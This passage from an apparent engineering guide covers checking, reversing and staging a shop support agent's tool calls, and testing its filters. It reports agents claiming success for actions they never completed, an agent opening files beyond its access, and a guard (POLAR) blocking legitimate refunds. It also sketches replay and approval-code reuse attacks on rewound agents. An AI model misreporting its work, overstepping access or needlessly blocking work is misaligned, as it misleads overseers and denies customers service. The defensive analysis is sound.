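Language models can also check tool calls, and may detect problems that fixed rules miss, such as a politely worded email that threatens a customer. But the results vary with the agent's model and the kind of task.

*RAIL Guard* (2026) compared how often agents executed unsafe tool actions when a guard checked only text and when it checked actions before they ran. For agents handling financial transactions, the unsafe rate rose from 4.5% to 6.5% with the text-only check. For system administration and work with files or databases, the rate started much higher, at 21.5%, and was harder to reduce.

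In the same test, the text check did better for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had an unsafe execution rate of 2.4% with text-only evaluation and 6.8% with evaluation before each action. *RAIL Guard* attributes this to a close match between Claude's refusals and its tool use. This is plausible because Claude also had the closest match in Cartagena and Teixeira's study. But a text check can prevent an action only if it runs before the action, so the result does not support waiting until the final answer to run the check.

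A model that writes safer text can still use tools less safely. *RAIL Guard* found that GPT-5.3 did better than GPT-5.2 in its content evaluation (9.4% against 17.0%), but had an unsafe tool execution rate of 16.8%, about twice GPT-5.2's 8.0%. The shop should therefore repeat its tool tests whenever it changes the agent's model, even if the new model's replies look safer.

*ToolSafe* (2026) tests how well guard models judge individual tool calls that an agent proposes. Some of the models can give one of three safety ratings. When the middle rating counted as safe, the nine reported scores for TS-Guard, the paper's own guard, ranged from 53 to 91 out of 100. This wide range makes it risky to rely on TS-Guard alone for payments. When the exact rating was required, TS-Guard did best overall among four models, though its developers also designed the benchmark.

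A guard model that receives only the proposed call also lacks facts needed to judge a refund, such as who placed the order. The guard would be more useful to the shop for reading the free text of emails, after fixed checks have confirmed the recipient.

### Choosing checks for each tool

The right checks depend on how much harm a wrong tool call could do and whether the shop could reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for full reversal. The system must have saved the earlier state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An email to a stranger fails the last condition as soon as the stranger opens it. A refund fails the second if the shop needs the customer or the payment company to return the money.

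| | Small harm | Large harm |
|---|---|---|
| The shop can restore everything | Argument checks | Argument checks and a dry run |
| The shop can offset part of the harm | Argument checks and a spending limit | The same checks, plus human approval |
| Nobody can reverse it | Argument checks with a fixed list of permitted recipients or values | Human approval every time, or no such tool |

Staging can move some actions to a safer row by delaying their effects.

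The labels that tool developers supply are an unreliable basis for this choice. Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels of 481 tools that use the Model Context Protocol with their own ratings of how reversible each tool's actions are. The two differed for 118 tools. For 20 of these, the labels would have let a call run without approval when the ratings required it. The ratings are also uncertain, because when one of the researchers reviewed 148 of them with help from an AI system, only 75 stayed the same. The shop has only three tools, so it can judge each one itself:

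| Call | Possible harm | Checks before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| `lookup_customer` for the customer's own order | Small, but data can leak later | Match the customer and return only the necessary fields |
| `issue_refund` up to £80 | Small and partly reversible | Compare with the order, check earlier refunds and apply the daily limit |
| `issue_refund` from £80 to £200 | Larger and partly reversible | The same checks, plus human approval |
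| `send_email` with a fixed refund template | Small but irreversible | Match the recipient to the order and confirm that the refund succeeded |
| `send_email` with free text | Possibly large and irreversible | Match the recipient, then run moderation and redaction, with a person reviewing anything flagged |
| `send_email` to any other address | Possibly large and irreversible | Reject the call or require human approval |

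A rough calculation can show where to put the £80 boundary. Suppose one refund in 500 is still wrong after the automatic checks, and a reviewer catches 80% of those. Each review takes 30 seconds and costs 12.5p at a wage of £15 an hour. Approval saves money when:

refund × share of refunds that are wrong × share of errors caught > cost of a review

The boundary is £0.125 ÷ (0.002 × 0.8), or about £78. The shop should replace these invented figures with its own and add the cost of an unhappy customer. The calculation is harder for emails because a disclosed home address has no obvious price.

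### Delay and the number of approvals

Every check before a tool runs adds delay. Database comparisons are usually quick, but a guard model may have to write out its reasoning first. *ToolSafe* reports that TS-Guard produced an average of 202 tokens per check and a maximum of 349. At 50 tokens a second, those would take about four and seven seconds. A four-second delay in sending an email would probably go unnoticed, but checking ten tool calls in a run would add about 40 seconds, so it makes sense to reserve the guard for calls that fixed rules can't settle.

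Checks can also stop legitimate work. In Cartagena and Teixeira's study, 3.8% of legitimate runs triggered the rules against forbidden calls. The rate ranged from 0% for Claude to 14.2% for DeepSeek, which tended to make more calls than the task required. In one case, DeepSeek requested the entire configuration after it had already found the setting it needed. The shop could reduce such interruptions by clearly telling the agent why a call was blocked and allowing it one narrower request.

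Too many approval requests may be a more serious problem than delay, because a tired reviewer could start approving everything. Waghmare and Sufi estimated how often different rules would trigger approval requests by replaying recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 1,209 ordinary runs and 29 runs in which an attack succeeded and they could identify the action responsible.

| When the software asks a person | Attacks it would have paused | Requests in ordinary runs | Requests per ordinary run |
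|---|---:|---:|---:|
| For high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 | 0.90 |
| For actions that write or change something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 | 1.57 |
| Also for sending data out after reading some | 29 of 29 | 1,904 | 1.57 |

The last rule requires approval when an agent that has read data calls a tool that could send that data to an unapproved destination. It paused 11 more attacks than the second rule, with only nine more approval requests in ordinary runs. But it paused those 11 only because it counts a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out. Waghmare and Sufi also excluded 18 successful attacks because they couldn't identify the action responsible, so the perfect score doesn't mean the rule would stop every attack.

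At 1.57 approvals per run and 30 seconds per approval, 1,000 customer requests would take about 13 hours to review. The shop's own rules should require far less reviewing. If 5% of requests involved a large refund or an unusual email, reviewers would need about 25 minutes.

These counts measure the amount of review work but not how attentive the reviewers are. In the earlier calculation, if tired reviewers caught only 20% of wrong refunds instead of 80%, the boundary would rise from £78 to about £310. That is above the shop's £200 limit, so on these figures approval would cost more than it saved for every refund. The shop can measure reviewers' attention by occasionally adding test refunds with known errors and recording how often reviewers reject them.

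Letting reviewers approve future calls in advance reduces the number of approval requests, but it can also remove the check. In one Strands example, a person can answer "t" for trust when the agent asks to delete files. The program stores that answer and skips approval for later deletions in the same session, even of different files. For the shop, it would be safer to limit trust to one order, one recipient and a maximum amount, so that approving Ms Okafor's £95 refund couldn't authorise another customer's.

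## Reversing, compensating or withholding an action's effects

If a mistake gets past the checks on a tool call, the shop's agent might refund £38 to Mr Lindqvist instead of Ms Okafor. Many agent toolkits can rewind an agent to an earlier checkpoint, but rewinding the shop's agent to before the refund would not recover the money from Mr Lindqvist.

### Rewinding the agent and restoring the world

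*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two parts. Epistemic state consists of the messages, tool results and reasoning accumulated in the agent's context. Software can always roll this back by deleting everything after a chosen point. World state is what the agent has changed outside itself, and software can roll back only some of it.

Rewinding only the agent can make things worse. The agent loses its record of everything after the checkpoint, including the refund, so it may issue the refund again.

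*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and related subjects, and found that they focus more on storing and retrieving an agent's state than on governing or recovering it.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes according to what recovery would take. The shop's actions fit as follows:

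| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state that nobody outside has seen change | Act, then notify | Editing a customer's record after saving the old version |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | A refund that the shop can still cancel for a small fee |
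| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | A refund that has reached the wrong customer |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without approval | An email, or any other disclosure of a customer's data |

An action's most serious effect determines its class. If a record edit also sends the old and new addresses to a marketing company, it belongs in R4, however good the shop's backups are. Calls that the software doesn't recognise also go in R4.

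Emails are harder to classify than the table suggests. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. A correction works if the agent wrote "£83" instead of "£38", but not if it disclosed Ms Okafor's address. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, so their policy would require approval even for a routine refund confirmation. They say that reversibility doesn't replace an assessment of harm, and the shop could reasonably exempt a fixed template from approval.

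Exact recovery may be uncommon. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and found that 203 had some effect. Of those 203, only 49 were labelled restorable or compensable, while 115 were labelled irreversible. These are draft labels for a selection of tools. A later review suggested that exact recovery is even rarer, since its sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, but the reviewer gave that rating to only two tools in the whole sample.

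### Restoring a record without erasing later work

Suppose the agent changes Ms Okafor's telephone number by mistake at 10:00, and a colleague updates her address at 10:05. If the shop then restores her record from a backup made just before the agent's change, it recovers the right telephone number but loses the new address.

Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edits to text files. When a person had since edited a different paragraph, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased that person's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to decide.

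In a database, the shop can restore the old telephone number only if the field still contains the number the agent entered. If a colleague has already corrected it, the colleague's number stays. The database's own rollback command may not help. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, the tool had made its changes permanent before it returned a result, so no open transaction was left to roll back.

### Sagas

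Some tasks change several systems, and no single backup covers them all. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed dividing a long-running database task into a "saga" of smaller transactions and letting other work run between them. The database system guarantees that either every transaction succeeds or compensating transactions run to amend the completed ones.

Suppose a customer orders a £38 kettle, and the shop's software has three steps to complete:

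| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the kettle in the warehouse | Release the kettle |
| 2 | Charge the customer £38 | Refund £38 |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the booking |

The third step fails because the courier doesn't deliver to the customer's island:

1. The software reserves the kettle and records that this step is complete.
2. It charges the card and records that too.
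3. The courier rejects the booking.
4. The software refunds the £38, which compensates for step 2.
5. It releases the kettle, which compensates for step 1.

If *T* is a transaction and *C* is its compensation, the sequence is *T*₁, *T*₂, *C*₂, *C*₁. Compensations run in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If the software released the kettle first and the refund then failed, another customer could buy the kettle before the first got their money back.

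Step 3 needs no compensation if the booking failed. But if the courier's reply never arrived, the booking may exist, and the software has to check whether it does before selecting what to reverse.

Even when a saga's compensating steps all succeed, some effects of the original actions remain. The customer's statement will list both the charge and the refund. If the order took the last kettle, someone else may have seen "sold out" and bought one from another shop.

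### Sagas for agents

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this pattern to groups of language-model agents. In one example, a trip includes a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne and a hotel in Cologne. If the last booking fails, the software can cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight, in that order. It records each step's inputs, results and dependencies, and uses these records to determine what to cancel and which part of the trip to plan again.

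The record has to be outside the model, because a model can lose track of facts in its own context. In one test, Chang and Geng asked Claude 3.7 to revise a Thanksgiving dinner plan after a flight delay. The new plan left the oven unattended and served dinner half an hour late, although the instructions ruled out both. An agent could lose track of a hotel booking in the same way.

Chang and Geng's March 2025 tests, which used four planning problems, provide little evidence that compensation works in practice. In the dinner problem, compensation meant cancelling schedule entries, which costs nothing and needs nobody's consent.

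STRATUS, a system of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, uses a related method. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), it divides a repair into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. An "Undo Agent" keeps a stack of completed actions and reverses them if the transaction fails. STRATUS uses a measure of the fault's severity to decide whether to keep the changes. This rule, called Transactional Non-Regression, is meant to avoid leaving the service worse than before.

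This suits server settings, which an operator can often change back, but an undo agent can do nothing useful about emails already sent. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research in this area, recommends rollback of agent actions, among other practices, but the evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

### Where compensation fails

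Compensation may come too late because someone has already acted. If the agent tells a customer that a kettle with a cracked base is safe, she may burn her hand before it sends a correction an hour later. Mr Lindqvist may already have spent the £38, and a courier may deliver a parcel before the cancellation arrives.

The shop may also have lost permission to reverse an action. A payment company might allow cancellations only until midnight, or the agent's access to an account might expire at the end of its run. Chang and Geng include cancellation policies and deadlines in SagaLLM's record of each booking. The shop could do the same for refunds and have its software alert someone before the deadline. Otherwise, a refund can move from R2 to R3 overnight without anyone noticing.

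A compensating action can cost money, such as a hotel's cancellation fee. It can also cause new harm. For example, an email asking a stranger to delete "Ms Okafor's address, 9 Mill Lane" discloses the address again. The software should therefore run the same checks on compensating actions as on any other tool call.

These costs don't depend on how capable the model is. Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has taken an action with no exact inverse, no later planning can avoid the cost of compensating for it. The shop would do better to change the tools, for example by asking its payment company for a way to cancel recent refunds, or to move irreversible steps to the end of the run.

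When only part of a run is wrong, the software needn't reverse everything. Suppose Ms Okafor asks for a refund, then decides she wants a new kettle instead. The order lookup is still useful, but the refund conflicts with her new request. Zhai and colleagues recommend returning to the point just before the earliest conflicting action that has no exact inverse. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this method produced results of about the same quality as restarting the task and wasted 14.6 times fewer steps.

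### How a retry can pay twice

A refund can also go wrong when the agent has made no mistake. The shop's software sends the request and the payment company pays, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. Without a reply, the software can't confirm the payment, so it sends the request again.

An idempotency key prevents the second payment. It is a reference that the software attaches to the request and reuses for every retry:

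| | Without a key | With the key `refund-claim-92` |
|---|---|---|
| First request | The company pays £38, and the reply is lost | The company pays £38 and stores the key with the result, and the reply is lost |
| Retry | The company pays another £38 | The company finds the key and returns the stored result |
| Total paid | £76 | £38 |

The key has to identify the refund the shop intends to make. A new random key for each attempt would be useless. A key based only on the order number would block a legitimate second refund if another item in the order also turned out to be faulty. The customer's claim number works better. If a request arrives with an old key but a different amount, the payment company should reject it.

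The model should never write the key itself. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, gave an agent a simulated bank that used each transfer's reference as the key for recognising duplicates. In all ten trials where they restored the agent to a checkpoint just before the transfer, it wrote a new reference and the bank paid twice. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. Setting a model to its most predictable mode doesn't solve this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change what it writes.

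A dishonest supplier could also exploit this fault. If it runs one of the services that the agent uses, it could crash the agent just after each payment. The software would restore the checkpoint, and the agent would pay again under another reference. Every payment would look legitimate in the bank's records.

Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated calls or similar problems for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. They propose recording each irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model would compare any new call with the record. If the two meant the same thing, the software would return the old result without running the tool. If the recipient or the amount had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly approved a new course of action. They haven't built this system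 yet, and the model that compares calls could make mistakes or be deceived.

Another system, Crab, saves and restores the agent's whole working environment. According to *Resume Means Resume* (2026), Crab gives a restored agent stored responses so that the agent doesn't repeat completed actions.

A restore can also bring back used approvals. Suppose a reviewer approves Ms Okafor's £95 refund with a single-use code. If someone rewinds the agent after it has used the code, the code is back in its context, and an employee could tell the agent to use it for a different customer. This worked both times Zheng and colleagues tried it with a server that checked only whether the code was genuine. A server that kept a list of used codes rejected every attempt.

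### Holding effects until the whole task passes

Preventing a bad effect is better than compensating for it, but some mistakes are visible only near the end of a run. Staging delays the effects until then. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that treats an agent's task as one transaction. The shop's run would go like this:

1. The agent edits a customer's record. The software makes the change in a private copy, which the agent can read but nobody else can.
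2. The agent calls `issue_refund`. The software puts the refund in an outbox, with an idempotency key, and doesn't contact the payment company.
3. The agent calls `send_email`, and the email joins the refund in the outbox.
4. The software checks the record edit, the refund and the email together.
5. If they pass, it updates the real record and releases the refund and the email. If they fail, it discards the private copy and cancels both.

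With an outbox, even a filter on the final answer could stop the refund and the email, if the shop also staged the answer and ran the filter before releasing anything. The software could also apply the £200 limit to the total of an order's staged refunds.

Cordon also records lineage, meaning which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. Suppose the agent looks up Mr Lindqvist's record by mistake, summarises it and puts the summary in an email to Ms Okafor. A rule can block the email because it derives from another customer's record, even if the summary contains nothing that a redaction filter would recognise. But the rule could be too strict if the software assumes that everything the agent has read influences every later message, because one mistaken lookup would then block all later messages in the run.

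#### Results for Cordon

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks, each designed to end in a harmful effect such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the agent caused the harm in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 before the effect, detected five afterwards and missed 26.

The comparison is less decisive than it appears from the totals. The 45 tasks combine nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, so each defence was tested on only five tasks. Chen and colleagues also designed the tasks around dangers that become visible over several steps, the kind Cordon is designed to detect. On ordinary tasks, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it, scoring 90.0% against 87.5% on a customer-service benchmark and 100% in both cases on a set of computer tasks.

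On the 45 risky tasks, the average time, including the wait for approval, rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when a person approved every request. It fell to 23.6 seconds when the person rejected risky actions, because those runs ended early. Rejections wouldn't save time in this way on ordinary customer requests.

Undoing staged changes to files took a median of 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its work in all 15 trials. Two common recovery commands in Git, a system for tracking file versions, left a median of 73 differences and passed none of the trials. Cordon can't undo effects this way once it has released them. If the payment company accepts the refund and the mail server then rejects the email, the shop still has to compensate for the refund. After a crash, Cordon doesn't resend an effect that may have gone out unless there is evidence that sending it again is safe.

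#### Effects that can't wait

An agent can't continue without a result that its next step depends on. The shop's agent has to read the order before it can calculate the refund, so `lookup_customer` must run immediately. Cordon lets reads run live and records what they return. This is safe for the shop's own database, but a web search for "kettle burns Ms Okafor Aldermouth" discloses her name as soon as it runs. The software has to check such a search before running it, because holding it would leave the agent without results.

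Questions have the same problem. If the agent needs a photograph of the broken kettle, the request has to reach Ms Okafor before she can reply. The shop can split the task there by checking and releasing the question, then starting a new transaction when she answers. A courier booking may also have to go ahead early if the confirmation email has to include the tracking number. The shop could book a courier it can cancel without charge or send the tracking number in a later email.

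Staging also changes what the agent can truthfully say. While the refund is in the outbox, the tool should return the status "pending" to the model, not "paid". The software should hold the message "Your refund has gone through" until the payment company confirms the refund.

Some effects bypass the outbox. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to operations that pass through Cordon and have effects it can observe. A tool with hidden side effects, or one that runs on another company's servers, may fall outside those limits. For unsupported tools, Cordon either blocks the call or records that it can't guarantee a rollback.

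### Refusing actions that score too low

Kang, Cho and colleagues designed POLAR to reject a call before it runs if the software can't find a good enough way to reverse it. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be undone. When the agent proposes a call, the software searches these rules for a sequence of reversing steps and gives each a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1, and an effect that leaves the system scores 0. For a step that only compensates:

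score = confidence in the rule × (1 − share lost)

If the shop had 90% confidence in its rule for cancelling refunds and counted the loss as 20%, the score would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, so combining that refund with a record edit that scores 0.99 still gives 0.72, and adding an email lowers it to 0. POLAR rejects anything below 0.80, so it would refuse both sequences.

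Kang, Cho and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in three areas of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and area. In airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, the area most like the shop's work, five of the six did worse, and gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked that model's calls to return delivered items more often than any other call, though a return is often what the customer wants.

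Even the airline gains may not come from judging reversibility. In a separate test with one model, Kang, Cho and colleagues removed most of the rules, so POLAR blocked nearly every call that changed anything. The gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 with all the rules. Task scores don't measure harm, so the study can't show how many dangerous calls POLAR prevented.

For the shop, a low score is a better reason to ask for approval than to refuse. POLAR has a setting that asks the user to confirm, but Kang, Cho and colleagues couldn't verify that setting's results well enough to compare it with blocking. The customer's consent also wouldn't protect the shop if the customer were trying to defraud it.

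### What a check can still do afterwards

A check that runs too late to prevent one disclosure can still prevent the next. Suppose a fault makes one email in ten include another customer's address, and the agent sends 40 emails an hour. If a filter checks each email just after it is sent and stops the agent at the first leak, only one address leaks. If someone instead reviews the emails after eight hours, about 32 addresses will have leaked.

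Stopping the agent may not be enough if other software still has its credentials, so the shop should also revoke the keys the run used for payments and email. It can then restore the records the agent changed, while keeping later edits. After restoring a backup, it should check that the revoked keys still don't work. Zheng and colleagues cite a fault report for HashiCorp Vault, software that stores credentials, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a saved copy of the database.

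The shop can do much less about effects outside its own systems. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a software package published by one of its models had run on 15 systems. Withdrawing a package prevents new downloads, but each system's owner has to find and repair what the package has already done.

A late check also lets the shop warn the people affected. If Ms Okafor knows that a stranger has her address and telephone number, she can be wary of a caller who claims to be from the shop. Article 33 of the GDPR requires the shop to report a personal-data breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Article 34 also requires the shop to tell the people affected when the risk to them is high.

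The 72 hours start when the shop becomes aware of the disclosure, which may be long after it happened. An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August. The GDPR's deadline may not apply in that case because Medicare is a US health insurance programme, but a shop that never reviews its agent's tool calls could easily have a similar delay.

The report to the authority must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the shop's response, with approximate numbers of people and records where possible. To write it, the shop needs to know which records the agent read and who received its messages. If the shop has deleted its logs to protect privacy, it may have to warn every customer whose record the agent could have opened. A short log of each call's time, tool, customer number and recipient would usually be enough to identify the people to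 warn, without storing their addresses again.

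## Testing the filters together

Even if each of the shop's checks works on its own, the agent may still refund the wrong person or email someone's address to a stranger. Before customers use the agent, the shop should run it with every filter switched on, in a copy of its systems where mistakes do no harm. The copy needs a database of fictitious customers, a simulated payment company, and a mail server that stores messages instead of delivering them.

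### An acceptance test for the support agent

1. List the channels. The shop writes down who can receive content from each one and which systems each tool can change.
2. Plant fictitious identifiers. Every invented customer gets a unique name, address, telephone number and account number, so a leaked value reveals which record it came from. Some filters ignore reserved test numbers, so the shop first confirms that the filter flags each value in a plain sentence. It also plants facts that no pattern can find, such as the purchase of a hearing aid, because agents often paraphrase.
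3. Plant disallowed content. A well-behaved model might not write a single insult in 1,000 runs, which would leave the moderation filter with nothing to catch. The shop can instead replace the model's output with a prepared draft just before the filter runs. It should include acceptable drafts that resemble the bad ones, to count false alarms.
4. Run normal tasks, such as Ms Okafor's refund, and record what each filter receives as well as what it decides.
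5. Run the same tasks with faults.
6. Compare the database, the payment records and the mail server before and after each run.

The shop should write down the correct final state before each run. For the faulty tasks, it might be:

| Fault | Correct state afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ms Okafor gives order 4471 instead of 4417 | No refund and no email |
| The payment company's reply never arrives | One refund of £38, even after a retry |
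| The redaction filter times out | The email is still in the outbox |
| The filter blocks the final answer | One refund, one email, and a fixed message on the screen |
| `lookup_customer` returns Mr Lindqvist's record by mistake | None of his details in any channel |

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, checks whether the database after each task exactly matches the correct result supplied with the task. Software writes both databases in the same standard form and computes a hash of each, a short code that changes if any value changes. The task passes if the hashes match. Otherwise, the software lists the differences. *EVA-Bench* checks the sign-in data separately because customers have more than one valid way to sign in. The shop would need similar exceptions for times and payment references, which differ in every run.

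Comparing the whole database also catches effects that nobody thought to look for. If the agent refunds order 4417 correctly but also changes Mr Lindqvist's phone number, a check of order 4417 alone would miss the second change.

A lookup changes nothing in the database, so this comparison can't detect when the agent reads a record it doesn't need. To detect that, the shop has to compare the list of lookups with what the task required and search every channel for the planted values.

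### Why a clean transcript is not a pass

A transcript records the messages and tool calls in a run. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, the final state of the systems around the agent. For example, an agent may write "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database contains no reservation.

*STAGE-Claw* (2026) describes a run in which the agent wrote a high-quality briefing but saved the appointments in a file instead of creating them in the calendar. Someone who read only the briefing would have passed the run.

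*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 507 business tasks in a simulated company. A run passed only if every check on the final state passed. A partial refund, for example, passed only if the order and the refund were correct and no other customer's record had changed.

On average, 10.3% of a model's failed runs involved a tool call that succeeded but produced the wrong state, and the agent sometimes still reported success. In another 79.9%, the agent didn't recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes continued as if the action had worked. Li, Ko and colleagues gave each failure only one label, so these percentages are a rough guide to causes.

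Over 20 runs of each task, Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of runs but passed all 20 on only 47.5% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of tasks at least once but only 11% every time. One successful refund is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed.

Repeating a few tasks is not enough either, because a small test could easily omit the tasks where Claude's failures are concentrated. If each run had an independent 66.5% chance of passing, Claude would pass all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of tasks. The real figure is far higher because the failures are concentrated in particular tasks.

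### Two filters that miss the same items

Suppose the shop runs two redaction filters on each email and masks whatever either one finds. The first misses 5% of planted items and the second misses 20%. If their errors are independent, together they miss 5% × 20%, or 1%. But if the second filter also misses every item the first one misses, the combined miss rate is still 5%.

Most cases fall in between. With *a* and *b* for the two miss rates and φ for the correlation between the filters' misses:

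both miss = *ab* + φ√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

| Overlap between the filters' misses | Missed by both, out of 1,000 | Combined miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0% |
| Independent (φ = 0) | 10 | 1% |
| Mild correlation (φ = 0.2) | 27 | 2.7% |
| As much as possible (φ = 0.46) | 50 | 5% |

Even a mild correlation nearly triples the miss rate that the shop would expect from multiplying.

Filters trained on similar data tend to make the same errors because the same examples were missing from their training. If two name detectors learned from texts with few Nigerian surnames, both may miss "Okafor". Buying filters from different companies may not prevent this. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods.

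The most direct measurement of whether filters miss the same cases comes from filters that check requests, not outputs. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested all 21 pairs of seven monitors on 344 harmful requests. In 15 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than independence would predict. The excess was modest, at worst 203 shared misses when independence predicted 180. However, Karne chose requests that the protected model would answer, and the monitors tended to miss those requests, so the selection may hide some of the overlap.

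Studies of language models as judges find stronger correlations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

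In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked five models which of two responses was better. They gave each model two prompts and counted each combination of model and prompt as a separate judge, for a total of ten. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. By a standard formula, the ten votes therefore contained about as much information as 3.5 independent votes (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21)). Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Incorrect labels could explain part of this, because accurate models would all disagree with the same wrong label.

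In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 51 items (5.1%), though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When several models all approve an email, their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be.

The shop will usually gain more by combining checks that work differently. A pattern rule for account numbers, a named-entity model and a comparison with the order database share no training data. Mixing models can also help. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. But the smaller models were less accurate, and adding them to a panel doesn't always improve its decisions.

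A second filter also adds false alarms. Karne tested pairs of monitors that flagged a request if either monitor did. With the combined false-positive rate held at 1%, no pair beat the best single monitor. The shop should run both filters on the same planted items, count the items that both miss, and compare the pair with a single filter at a lower threshold.

A language model used to grade the test could miss errors that it shares with the filters. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate less accurate models, because a judge accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself. The shop avoids this problem by planting items whose right answers it already knows.

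### What 300 tests without a miss can show

Suppose the filters really miss 1% of the items they should catch. The chance that they would still catch all of 300 independent test items is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A perfect result would be even less likely with a higher miss rate. After 300 tests without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 1%. For *n* tests:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

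| Tests | Misses | 95% upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The 1.3% given earlier for 300 acceptable responses was the top of a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.

The tests have to be independent. If the shop writes 30 emails and turns them into 300 by using ten different names in each, a filter that handles one version will probably handle the other nine. In the worst case, the shop has only 30 useful tests, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

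The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. A test on 300 English emails doesn't measure how a filter handles Spanish, and the bound for the whole set can hide poor performance on a rare type of data. If only three of the 300 items are home addresses and the filter catches all three, the upper bound for addresses is 63%. Performance can vary widely between types of case. In the policy test described earlier, Llama Guard 4 did well on cybersecurity but scored close to zero on the GDPR.

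Text tests, however many there are, can't show whether a filter blocks harmful images. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only filters blocked none of 100 harmful items presented as images, because the test software removed the image before it called the filter. The same filters worked normally on text. If customers or the agent can send screenshots, the shop needs separate tests for them.

### Filters with opposite mistakes

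*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models as moderators on about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks. About half the items were harmful. Most items were prompts or general statements, so the results describe moderation broadly rather than output filters in particular.

| Model | Correct decisions | Acceptable items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 27% | 8% |
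| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 15% | 26% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68% | 10% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 85% | 8% |

Gemma and Qwen made almost the same number of correct decisions, but Qwen missed more than three times as many harmful items. Llama flagged too much and OLMo too little. These models are small and fairly old, but the newer gpt-5.4-mini still missed 19% of the harmful items. Four trained guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but Llama Guard 3 missed about a third of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed half.

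Hu combines both kinds of error into one cost. If *p* is the share of content that is harmful and a miss costs *c* times as much as a false alarm:

cost = (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate + *p* × *c* × miss rate

With 1% harmful content and *c* = 10, using no filter costs 0.10, less than either OLMo (0.15) or the more accurate Qwen2.5-32B (0.19). OLMo costs less than Qwen even though it misses over half of the harm. Neither model is worth running unless a miss costs more than 20 times as much as a false alarm, so the shop should include "no filter" in any such comparison.

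#### Better calibration with the same decisions

A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The general models in Safety-Flag averaged 94% confidence and 74% accuracy.

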